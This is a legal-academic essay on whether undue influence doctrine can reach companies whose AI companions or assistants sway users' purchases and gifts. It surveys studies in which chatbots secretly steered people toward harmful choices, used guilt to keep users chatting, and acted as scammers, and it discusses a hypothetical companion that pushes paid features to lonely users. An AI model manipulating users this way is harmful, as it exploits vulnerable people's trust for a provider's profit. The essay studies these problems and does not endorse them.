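Undue influence claims usually concern a transaction that benefited the dominant party, so the more relevant experiments are those in which the AI had an aim of its own. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional difficulties. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low starting price whose subscription cost more in the end. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular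 harmful option.

People deciding on purchases switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one, according to the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. For decisions about emotional difficulties, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third assistant, which had a hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics, was about as effective as the manipulative assistant, which had only the hidden aim.

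Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the purchasing scenarios, 86.8% of those who had dealt with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. With the assistant that had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs. An instruction to favour the provider's own product, without a manipulative script, might be enough to produce a sale like that of the planning service the woman bought on her assistant's recommendation.

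But the experiment by Sabour and colleagues made participants easy to steer. The products were fictional and unbranded, so participants could not look them up or rely on past experience. They chose for an invented buyer and lost nothing by choosing badly. The manipulative assistants also had information about each participant's personality. However, the researchers had screened out people with reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to steer. The experiment shows that people will take biased advice when they have little else to go on, but not that they are unable to refuse it.

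Shopping experiments suggest that disclosure may not help much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 2,012 participants and five advanced models, that tested whether a chatbot could direct shoppers to sponsored products. The researchers thought the effects were large enough to shift consumer demand substantially if companies used the method widely. In one condition, they told participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". They suspect that people noticed the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's arguments. If they are right, the price on the widower's screen and a notice about the company's commercial interest would inform him without making him more critical of what the companion said.

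*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how AI companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played a user on six popular apps, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each. Five of the apps gave an emotionally manipulative reply 37.4% of the time on average, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companies evidently do not have to build companions this way.

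The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. People stayed for 16 seconds on average after a polite goodbye from Jessie, 98 seconds if she said she wanted to say one more thing before they went, and 63 seconds if she described grabbing them by the arm. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra engagement.

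This is good evidence that a companion can get people to do something they had just decided not to do, but staying a little longer in a chat is a very small thing. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and found that 75% of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many of them were being polite. People who spend another minute excusing themselves to a chatbot are still making their own decision, though the same politeness might do them more harm if they talked to it every evening and the request was for money.

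An experiment called *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, cited in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), compared an AI system acting as a scammer with human operators over a week of conversation. The AI system got 46% of people to comply, and the human operators got 18%. This suggests that an AI system can build trust and exploit it at least as well as a person can. However, the experiment concerns deliberate fraud, for which the law already offers other remedies, and more than half of the people did not comply with the AI system.

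### Attachment over several weeks

The widower's case developed over months, but few trials last longer than one conversation. Kirk and colleagues ran a longer one, in which 2,028 participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions more "relationship-seeking", meaning warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, and others colder and more formal. They also varied whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model could access earlier conversations.

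The warmer versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt about 10 points better understood than people who used the colder versions. They scored less than 3 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance, with discussing emotional matters raising it by almost 9 points compared with discussing politics.

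Meanwhile, people's enjoyment of the warmer versions faded. They initially rated these versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness at parting from the AI still grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which a person keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of this pattern, while the largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more.

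The 23% figure describes the direction in which users' ratings moved over a month. It does not mean that 23% of users became dependent on AI, had trouble stopping, neglected other people or made worse decisions. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the warmer version was combined with emotional conversation, about one more person showed it for every 11. These effects are modest for the average user, but across millions of users they would add up to many people.

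A month of use did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Conversations with the warmer versions briefly lifted people's mood, but this effect faded over the weeks. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers think the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, because it ended up no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once.

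In *Morley v Loughnan*, Henry's devotion faded when Loughnan was away, which suggests testing an AI's influence by removing access to it. The end of the trial was a weak version of that test. Sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. This shows attachment, but the trial did not examine whether participants made different decisions after losing access.

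A model's memory of its user seems to matter less than one might expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations made the model seem a little more like a friend but otherwise mostly had no effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model had either a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of the person's answers to a long personal questionnaire, or no information about them. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it, not because it had information about them. Personalisation did somewhat change how they shared information and sought advice. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised reported advice-following only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

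These results weaken the idea that an AI system's influence over a user comes from intimate knowledge of them, though five days or even a month is a short time to build up such knowledge. They also cast some doubt on the effect of the extra memory the widower paid for.

### What people hand over in real conversations

Trials can measure averages, but they rarely capture the few people who defer completely to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to check the conversations for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make decisions that depended on their values.

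Severe cases of each kind appeared in less than 0.1% of conversations. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Some users deferred to the assistant to an extreme degree. They asked it what to say to a partner, sent its wording unchanged and came back for the next message. A few called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others consulted it before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations that showed at least moderate dependence came from people who seemed to have no other working source of support. These users resemble Henry Morley much more than they resemble the participants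 in any trial.

In nearly all these cases the user asked to be told what to do, and pushback was rare. The older cases suggest that such a request is not enough to show free choice, although a provider might argue that it is. Henry Morley invited himself to live with the Loughnans, and Mrs Lyon sought out Home. But asking for direction does not prove dominance either. Sharma and colleagues similarly do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They are concerned with whether it leads people to false beliefs or to choices that do not reflect their own values.

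Few of the 1.5 million conversations contained direct evidence that users had acted against their own values or taken on false beliefs. Evidence that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, which would be roughly 270 conversations. Typically the user had sent a message written by the assistant and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Evidence that a user had taken on false beliefs was more common, at 0.048%, and most of these users went on believing them.

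The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. The figures are also shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who uses an assistant every day has hundreds of conversations a year, so the share of users who ever defer this much could be well above the share of conversations, or a small number of very heavy users could account for most of the cases. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell which is true. Several of them worked at Anthropic. Claude is also a general assistant, and an app sold for romance might show a different pattern.

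In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average only where there were signs that the user had already acted and regretted it. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect undue influence would therefore tend to notice it too late.

### Older and isolated users

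The evidence on age does not strongly support the common belief that older users, like the widower, are easily led. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, younger people were more likely than older people to follow the AI's advice. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment with misleading AI explanations in which trust fell most among people aged 65 and over, while the youngest users barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. The oldest group was small, however.

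Older people worry about being exploited. *GrandGuard* (2026) draws on a workshop and five interview studies with older adults, carers and others, who raised concerns about scams, excessive trust and privacy. One participant reported receiving hundreds of calls from people pretending to be from Medicare, the American public health insurer. These accounts show what older people think might go wrong, but they do not measure how often AI systems have misled them.

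Isolation and attachment may be better guides than age. In the Claude conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs that the user had actually been affected were more common when the user was strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, but it fits *Morley v Loughnan*, where affection and obedience grew together. It would also help the widower more than any figure about pensioners.

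Many of the experiments could not have included someone like him. Several recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and older people who use it are likely to be more confident with technology than most people their age. Researchers also have good ethical reasons to exclude distressed people and to avoid causing participants real losses. An experiment that offered lonely, long-term users of an AI companion a bad purchase, to be made with their own savings, would come close to answering the legal question, but an ethics committee would be right to refuse it.

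A provider may be able to find out without such an experiment. It could compare what its long-standing users bought after the companion suggested a purchase with what similar users bought without a suggestion, and check whether the difference was greatest among those who talked to it most. Records showing that the heaviest users accepted almost every suggestion would be stronger evidence for the widower than any of the published trials.

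## Whose influence it is when the adviser is software

Even with good records of his dependence, the widower has to decide whom to sue. The companion's replies come from a model, a program that a developer trained on large amounts of text. The deployer, which may be a different company, built the app around that model and collected his £11,000. A third company may have paid the deployer to recommend its products. The widower would probably name the companion, because he trusted it.

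### Why the model cannot be the defendant

A claimant can sue only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company, that can own property and make contracts in its own name. An AI model is not a legal person. A judgment against it would also achieve nothing, because the widower's money went to the deployer.

Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI systems. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the difficulty is enforcement. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable person behind it, and giving it a legal name would not provide one. In the United States, the Missouri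 House bill *HB 1769* would rule out legal personhood for AI.

What a model writes can have legal consequences for somebody else. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, so a court could treat a chatbot's words as a company's without deciding what the chatbot is. Contract law already works this way. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a Connecticut statute that lets software form a contract even if no person knew of the contract or reviewed its terms. A deployer that takes payments through software could hardly deny responsibility for what the software wrote to obtain them.

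The doctrine of undue influence raises a further difficulty, because courts generally apply it to influence between humans. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (2026), the Australian law professors Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant accept that AI services can give people expert, personalised help with decisions, but point to concerns about undue influence on users' choices. They observe that AI is not sentient and pursues purposes defined by humans, without understanding. According to the University of Melbourne's *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*, their article explores whether and how the doctrine can respond to dealings between AI services and consumers.

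If the dominant party must have a mind, the companion cannot qualify. But if people defined its purposes, the influence may be theirs. *Lyon v Home* supports that conclusion. Mrs Lyon deferred to messages supposedly from her husband, but Home produced them, received the money and had to repay it. The deployer also produces the companion's messages and receives the money. The comparison is imperfect because Home was a fraud, while a deployer may tell its users plainly that the companion is a machine.

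### The developer and the deployer

When the same company trains a model and sells it to the public, there is one provider to sue. When one company develops the model and another deploys it, the deployer is usually the more natural defendant because it writes the companion's character, sets the prices and stores the conversations. The developer may have made the model warm and persuasive, but it deals only with the deployer, which pays a fee to use the model. The developer never received the widower's savings, so a court would not normally order rescission against it. He would be more likely to sue the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product.

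Ayres and Balkin divide responsibility for false and damaging statements among the companies involved. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to users, and each company's duty depends on its part in the process. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks places any fiduciary duties on the deployer, because it put the system in front of a vulnerable user.

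### Impaired consent or exploitation

Suppose the son sues the deployer on his father's behalf, and the company's engineers testify that nobody meant the companion to take advantage of lonely people. Whether this testimony helps the company depends on what undue influence is, which has long been disputed.

In *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1995), Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that undue influence concerns the claimant's "excessive dependence", not wicked exploitation by the defendant. In their view, a court examines how the claimant came to decide, and the person who benefited may be blameless.

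The England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) is an example of this. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher of 72 who lived alone, met his neighbour Susan Osborn in 1998 when she found him holding on to some railings outside a supermarket. She took him home, and later did his shopping and brought him two meals a day. In September 1999, after he was admitted to hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money, which came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. He died that November, and a cousin sued to recover the gift. The trial judge let Mrs Osborn keep the money because he found that the idea was entirely Mr Pritler's, and that she was genuinely fond of him and had not betrayed his trust.

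The Court of Appeal ordered Mrs Osborn to return the gift. She conceded that Mr Pritler had trusted her and that the gift was large enough to raise the presumption. The remaining question was whether he had made it only after "full, free and informed thought". He had taken no advice. Nobody told him how much the investments were worth, what share of his money they were, or that selling them would create a tax bill of almost £50,000. The widower's position is similar in this respect, because the screen shows him the price of each item but not that he has spent half his savings.

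Mrs Osborn's barrister argued that a recipient could rebut the presumption by showing that her conduct was unimpeachable. Sir Martin Nourse replied that this would not rebut it, because the court intervenes on grounds of public policy and not because the recipient did something wrong. He did not think Mrs Osborn's conduct was unimpeachable anyway, because she had lied to the estate's solicitors after Mr Pritler's death. His reply was therefore not strictly necessary to the result, which somewhat weakens it as a precedent.

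The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, has since moved closer to Birks and Chin. In *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), as quoted by the London barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, the judges described undue influence as a situation in which a relationship gives one party so much influence over the other that the other does not exercise a free and independent judgement. They cited Birks and Chin for the view that it is unnecessary to classify undue influence as a civil wrong. The test of free judgement appears again in the court's decision in *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another v Vandyke Jude* (2024).

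Mills (2023), in *Undue Reticence on Undue Influence*, doubts that this settles the matter. He finds it unclear how much of Birks and Chin's theory the judges accepted. They approved a passage from *Pesticcio v Huet* that calls the claimant a "victim", which suggests to him that bad conduct is still relevant. English courts also need not follow the Privy Council, though they take its decisions seriously.

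Rick Bigwood answered Birks and Chin in 1996 with an article whose title asks whether undue influence is "impaired consent" or "wicked exploitation", and he argued for exploitation. Haughey, in *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence*, quotes Bigwood's later description of actual undue influence as conduct that is "straightforwardly coercive, exploitative, manipulative or deceptive". It makes sense to focus on the defendant because people often make dependent and foolish decisions, and a court that takes money from someone should have a reason that concerns that person, not just the claimant's weakness.

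Lord Nicholls's language in the House of Lords favours Bigwood. He described a typical case as one in which a trusted person "betrays this trust by preferring his own interests" and so abuses his influence. Mrs Osborn's barrister relied on a similar passage in *Etridge*. Sir Martin Nourse's answer, which matters for AI, was that Lord Nicholls was describing what a court presumes once the claimant has proved the relationship and the suspicious transaction. On that reading, the claimant does not have to prove the betrayal separately.

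Lord Justice Bowen took a position between these two views in *Allcard v Skinner*. He called the rule "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient of the gift", and one of the judges in *Hammond* quoted him. On this account, the court's reason concerns the recipient, as Bigwood's side would want, but she may have to return a gift even if she did nothing wrong to obtain it.

Haughey treats presumed undue influence as a branch of fiduciary law, in which a fiduciary's motives and state of mind are irrelevant. His approach would prevent the deployer from using its good intentions as a defence. But the widower would then have to show that the deployer had acquired its influence for the limited purpose of acting in his interest. Since *Hopcraft*, an English court would be reluctant to accept that about a company selling a product.

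### A system with no intentions

If undue influence is a matter of impaired consent, it hardly matters that the companion has no mind. The court would ask whether the widower depended on the companion so heavily that he no longer judged its suggestions for himself. The engineers' good intentions would be irrelevant, as would Mrs Osborn's affection.

This view needs a limit, however. A man who buys a boat because he slavishly follows a book of horoscopes has perhaps decided no more freely than the widower, but no court would make the boatyard take the boat back, because the boatyard had nothing to do with the book. The Privy Council's test provides the limit, because it refers to influence arising from a relationship between two parties. The deployer meets the test only if the widower's relationship with the companion counts as a relationship with the deployer. The deployer could reply that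 the widower barely knew its name, but Mrs Lyon did not think she was obeying Home either.

If undue influence is exploitation, somebody must have taken unfair advantage, and the court has to look for that person at the company. A manager who told the team to aim paid offers at lonely users would be enough. An executive who learned that a few isolated customers were spending their savings and left the offers running would probably be enough too. Without such evidence, the deployer could try to rebut the inference by proving that no one there knew the widower existed.

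That would be perverse, because the more of its selling a company handed over to software, the less its staff would know about any customer and the safer its income would be from claims of this kind. A customer who dealt only with software would have no employee to point to, whereas Mr Bundy could point to Mr Head.

### Supplying the missing state of mind

In earlier work on corporate fault, Bant proposed a way to find the intention in the company itself. Lawyers have traditionally looked for a company's state of mind in a senior individual, who in a large organisation may know little about what happens to customers. Her account, which she calls systems intentionality, has them look instead at the company's systems, policies and practices. Because people set up a system to achieve something, a court can infer what a company intended from the way its systems work, even if no single employee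 had the whole scheme in mind.

A deployer might retrain its AI companion every week on the conversations that led to a purchase. It has then adopted a procedure for finding what sells and doing more of it, even if nobody has written an instruction to exploit loneliness. If the procedure keeps producing sales to isolated people who have stopped questioning the companion, and the deployer keeps using it, a court could conclude that the deployer intends to profit from those people.

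This reasoning is harder to apply to a trained model than to a company policy. Somebody chose each step in a sales manual, whereas a model's behaviour emerges from training and may surprise the people who trained it. If a court infers an intention from whatever the model does, it will treat every bad effect as intended. The inferred intention also depends on how one describes the system. The same weekly retraining could be described as a way to increase sales, to please users or to exploit the lonely, and the company will naturally choose the most favourable description. Bant's account is most convincing where the company measured the effect on vulnerable users and carried on.

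Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions in the human sense, so they do not look for a real state of mind. When an intention is missing or hard to prove, judges can already ascribe one, as American tort law does when it treats someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as having intended it. They can also apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, whatever the defendant was thinking.

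Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design, maintain and use it to an objective standard. In their view, people should generally not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This principle applies directly to a company that knows nothing about its customers because it has automated its sales.

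They justify the difference in treatment by explaining why the law sometimes requires proof of what a person was thinking. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that someone prosecuted for online threats must have understood that he was putting people in fear, because otherwise people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Current AI programs have no liberty for such a rule to protect, and the prospect of liability does not deter them from speaking.

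Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation and copyright, but it extends easily to undue influence. A deployer can foresee that a man who confides in an AI companion every evening will buy what it recommends. A court could therefore treat the companion as if it had meant to use his trust, and hold the deployer responsible.

Gervais and Nay question whether AI agents lack intentions in every legally relevant sense. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court could use these factors to distinguish a companion that pursued a sale over several weeks from one that mentioned a paid feature once, but not to determine whether the widower had lost his independent judgement.

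Marks makes a related criticism of Ayres and Balkin, who would hold a company to a fiduciary's standard when its AI performs a fiduciary's functions. In his view, they assume an answer to the question of when an AI performs those functions. Their approach leaves the same gap in undue influence, because foreseeability does not establish that the widower's trust amounted to a relationship of influence.

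An objective standard could also leave him worse off than *Hammond* does. A deployer that tested the companion, warned users about overspending and set a sensible monthly limit might have taken reasonable care, and if his claim depended on carelessness, it could then keep his money. In *Hammond*, the Court of Appeal made Mrs Osborn return the whole gift without asking whether a reasonable neighbour would have behaved differently. Reasonable care is a better test of whether a company should pay compensation for harm than of whether it should keep a particular payment.

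### Recipients who did nothing wrong

English courts have long been willing to take money back from people who had no part in the influence. *The Liability of Third Party Volunteers for Undue Influence* (Ridge, 2023) describes the leading case, *Bridgeman v Green*, in detail. Henry Bridgeman gave away £5,000 under the influence of his servant George Green. Green received £2,600, his wife £400, his brother £1,000, and a lawyer £1,000, supposedly on trust for his son. In 1755 the Lord Chancellor ordered the full sum returned.

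On a rehearing in 1757, Lord Wilmot accepted that there was no evidence that Green's wife or brother had influenced anyone, but they still had to repay the money. He said that money that had come through a corrupt channel must go back, "let the hand receiving it be ever so chaste". Fifty years later, in *Huguenin v Baseley*, Lord Eldon applied the same rule to a clergyman's wife and children.

The rule covers volunteers, meaning people who gave nothing in return for what they received. Someone who gave value and had no notice of the influence is not liable. Ridge shows that modern judges have rarely applied the rule to volunteers, and sometimes write as if every recipient's liability depended on notice, but no court has overruled it. In *Hammond*, Mrs Osborn's son, who had received £106,000 of Mr Pritler's money from her, accepted that he would have to refund it if she was liable. He was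 not entirely innocent, since he had helped to cash in the investments.

Ridge finds that no single justification is enough to support the rule. The early judges worried that an influential person could otherwise keep the benefit by directing gifts to his family, but this hardly applies where the recipient is a stranger. A better reason is that the remedy is mild, since an innocent recipient returns what he was never meant to have and the court can allow for hardship. Gifts also need less protection than bargains, because commerce depends on people being able to rely on their contracts.

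Having given value for a payment is a defence only for third parties who did not exert the influence. A deployer would say that it gave value for every payment, since the widower received a year of conversation, some virtual gifts and a better memory for his companion. But if the companion's influence counts as the deployer's own, the deployer is in the position of George Green, not his brother, and cannot use this defence. The value it gave would then matter to whether the spending calls for explanation and how much the court should let it keep for the service.

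### A sponsored recommendation

In a variation on the earlier case, the woman buys a financial planning service because her assistant recommended it, but the service belongs to an outside firm that pays the assistant's provider for each sale. She wants her money back from the firm.

Unlike Green's wife, the firm gave value, so the claimant must show that the firm had notice of the undue influence or that the person who exercised it was acting as the firm's agent, as the Privy Council explained in *Nature Resorts*. Agency looks promising because a provider that promotes a firm's product for a fee is much more clearly acting for the firm than a husband who obtains his wife's signature is acting for the bank. Judges have been reluctant to call the husband the bank's agent because he is usually raising money for himself. Notice would be harder to prove because the firm knows that it has paid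 for recommendations but may not know that this customer has stopped questioning them.

Her claim should survive an objection from the firm that the provider was not a party to the purchase and that the firm's own staff had never spoken to her. According to a digest of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Naidoo and Another v Naidu and Others* (2000), the person who abuses a position of trust need not have sought a benefit for himself. She would still have to show that the purchase calls for explanation, which will be difficult if the service was useful and the price ordinary. Rescission would recover only what she paid the firm, so she would probably need a different claim, such as breach of fiduciary duty, to obtain the provider's commission.

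The disagreement over exploitation matters less in this example, because people at two companies agreed to sell recommendations that she would take as disinterested. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for banning undisclosed promotion in emotional or personal exchanges rather than leaving the problem to individual claims. He says such promotion erases the boundary between a market transaction and intimate communication. This argument is stronger for the widower's companion than for an assistant that someone uses mainly to manage debts.

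### Influence that nobody designed

Suppose instead that no sponsor is involved. A developer trains its model on users' ratings, and the model becomes warm and agreeable. A deployer builds a companion on it and lists paid features in the companion's instructions. Over time the companion mentions those features more often to users who sound lonely, because their conversations tend to turn to closeness and memory. Nobody at either company planned this or has noticed it.

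On the impaired consent view, the widower can recover from the deployer if he proves dependence and a transaction that calls for explanation. On the exploitation view he probably cannot, at least for payments he made before anyone at the company noticed the pattern. Bant's account would help him only a little, because neither company set up its system to find lonely buyers. Ayres and Balkin's would help more, because a developer that trains on approval would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable, given the published experiments on sycophancy.

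The impaired consent view seems to give the better result here. The deployer would return the money it obtained from someone who was no longer deciding freely, less a fair price for the service, but would not have to pay damages or admit to dishonesty. The deployer could reasonably object that it cannot run a business if it must refund customers whose dependence it could not detect, but this objection is weaker for a company that stores every conversation than for a shop.

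### A model run at home

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's help. The widower installs such a model on his own computer and gives it a name and a character. Some months later, at its suggestion, he gives £11,000 to a donkey sanctuary that does not know the companion exists. No company stores his conversations or can switch the companion off. The developer has received nothing from him, and he is in effect the deployer.

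Only the sanctuary could be sued for the money. It gave nothing in return, so under *Bridgeman v Green* it would have to repay the gift if it resulted from undue influence. A strict version of the impaired consent view might support repayment, because the widower's judgement is as impaired as it was when he paid the app company. But Lord Wilmot referred to the influence of "the person procuring the gift", and the Privy Council's test requires one party to have influence over another. There is no such person here, and the old concern that an influential man might enrich himself through his relatives does not apply either.

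The sanctuary should therefore probably keep the money, unless the widower can show another ground for recovering it, such as a lack of mental capacity. But if one of the sanctuary's supporters had altered the model to favour donkeys and put it online for lonely people to download, the supporter would have procured the gift, and the sanctuary would have to return the money even if it knew nothing about the plan.

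## Treating digital companies as information fiduciaries

After *Hopcraft*, the deployer of the widower's companion could argue in an English court that it never undertook to put his interests first. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, has argued since 2014 that American law should impose fiduciary duties on many digital companies because of what they know about their users, even if the companies promise nothing in their terms of service. He calls such a company an information fiduciary. He was thinking mainly of social media and search engines, but people tell AI companions things they would not type into either.

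### Balkin's argument

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, began with an ordinary fiduciary, who manages someone else's property and must not use it against them. He then supposed that the property was information. Lawyers, doctors and accountants already have such a duty, and may not disclose or exploit a client's secrets. He developed the idea in a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*.

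Balkin starts from the fact that many online services require people to give a company sensitive information about themselves. They cannot monitor how the company uses this information, because it keeps its operations secret, and they cannot foresee later uses. The company also encourages them to trust it. A patient is in much the same position with a doctor, whose work she cannot judge and who could misuse what she tells him. The law protects her by placing duties on the doctor, so Balkin concludes that it should place duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on the company.

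Balkin does not think users' consent is enough to protect them. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), he points out that a seemingly harmless fact, such as how quickly someone replies to messages, can reveal a lot when combined with other facts. People therefore cannot know what they are giving up when they click "agree". The duties he proposes would bind a company whatever its privacy policy said.

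Balkin also had a constitutional reason for choosing fiduciary law. An American company may argue that a law limiting what it discloses about people restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. But a state can stop a doctor from publishing a patient's secret even if a stranger would be free to repeat it. Balkin reasons that if companies are fiduciaries too, the state can regulate their use of personal data in the same way. David Pozen, one of his main critics, called this a fantasy in a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch. He said the Supreme Court had recently refused to treat professional speech differently from other speech in *National Institute of Family & Life Advocates v. Becerra*.

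### What the duties would forbid

The duties of care and confidentiality would require a company to keep data secure and to share it only with others who accept the same obligations. The duty of loyalty would bar it from profiting at its users' expense and require it to try to avoid conflicts of interest that might tempt it to do so. Balkin writes that, at a minimum, digital fiduciaries "may not act like con artists".

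Balkin's main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook allowed outsiders to collect its users' data, and the data scientist Aleksandr Kogan did so through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people logged in to take it, but Kogan also obtained the data of their Facebook friends, an estimated 87 million. He was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used the data to build psychological profiles for targeting advertisements. Balkin thinks Facebook failed all three duties, because it did not vet its partners properly, did not bind them to protect the data, and let them manipulate its users for profit.

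Loyalty would also limit what a company could do with data it kept to itself. Facebook once experimented on the moods of 700,000 users without their knowledge. An information fiduciary would have had to avoid unreasonable risks of harm, much as a university researcher must. A company also could not use people's data to addict or manipulate them. Balkin defines manipulation as influence that exploits a person's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits the manipulator or its allies, and leaves the person worse off. This resembles the abuse of influence that Lord Nicholls described in *Etridge*, but the duty would protect every user of the service, so the widower would not first have to prove that he depended on his companion.

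These duties are much weaker than a doctor's or lawyer's. Balkin accepts that a company may offer a free service in exchange for data and use the data to target advertisements, although he admits this creates "a perpetual conflict of interest". He would oppose a ban on targeted advertising. English law is much stricter about the profits a fiduciary makes from the role. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes a passage from the 2016 article on his blog TeachPrivacy in which the special duty is to avoid harming users' interests, whereas a solicitor has to do more for her client than avoid harm.

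Online services vary so much that legislators would struggle to say which ones should be fiduciaries, so Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law scholar at Harvard, proposed rewarding companies that volunteered. Balkin mentioned tax incentives and legal immunities as possible rewards. In 2016 the two men proposed a "grand bargain" under which companies that accepted the duties would be exempt from a wide range of state and local privacy laws.

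Balkin and Zittrain's *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* also warned that a company's ideology, or its ties to people with money or political aims, could distort the advice it gave users in ways that were hard to notice. This warning fits the assistant that recommended a paying firm's financial planning service better than it fits a social network.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

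The proposal met almost no academic criticism until Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Lina Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. She and Pozen agreed that the law should address dominant platforms, but doubted that the proposal was the right way to do it. Balkin restated and defended his theory in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020).

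Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when people use the site compulsively and give up more of their privacy. If Facebook had to serve its users as well, its directors might have to betray one group to satisfy the other. Balkin replied that the two sets of duties were fully consistent. He had apparently been less sure earlier, since Khan and Pozen reported, based on conversations with him, that he expected the law to curtail directors' duties to shareholders.

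*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) gives the reasoning behind Balkin's later position. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Under Balkin's proposal, the company itself would owe duties to users, and directors would have to ensure that it complied. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers in this way. Pozen himself quoted a Delaware ruling that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their sole end, but only within the limits of their legal discretion. A clear statutory duty to users would narrow that discretion, but directors could still interpret a vague one in shareholders' favour.

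Advertising is a harder problem for Balkin. In their *Symposium* essay, Khan and Pozen argued that Facebook would have little economic reason to put users first while only advertisers paid it, and that Balkin had ruled out dismantling this business model. Balkin replied that fiduciary duties would transform existing business models by giving companies a legal incentive to act in users' interests. But he would still allow targeted advertising, so the change would have to come from limits on how companies hold people's attention and share their data. Tuch adds that a strong selfish incentive is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, and accepts that strict duties might cost a company some of its income. The widower's deployer has no advertisers, but its interests still conflict with his because it earns more when he cannot stop spending.

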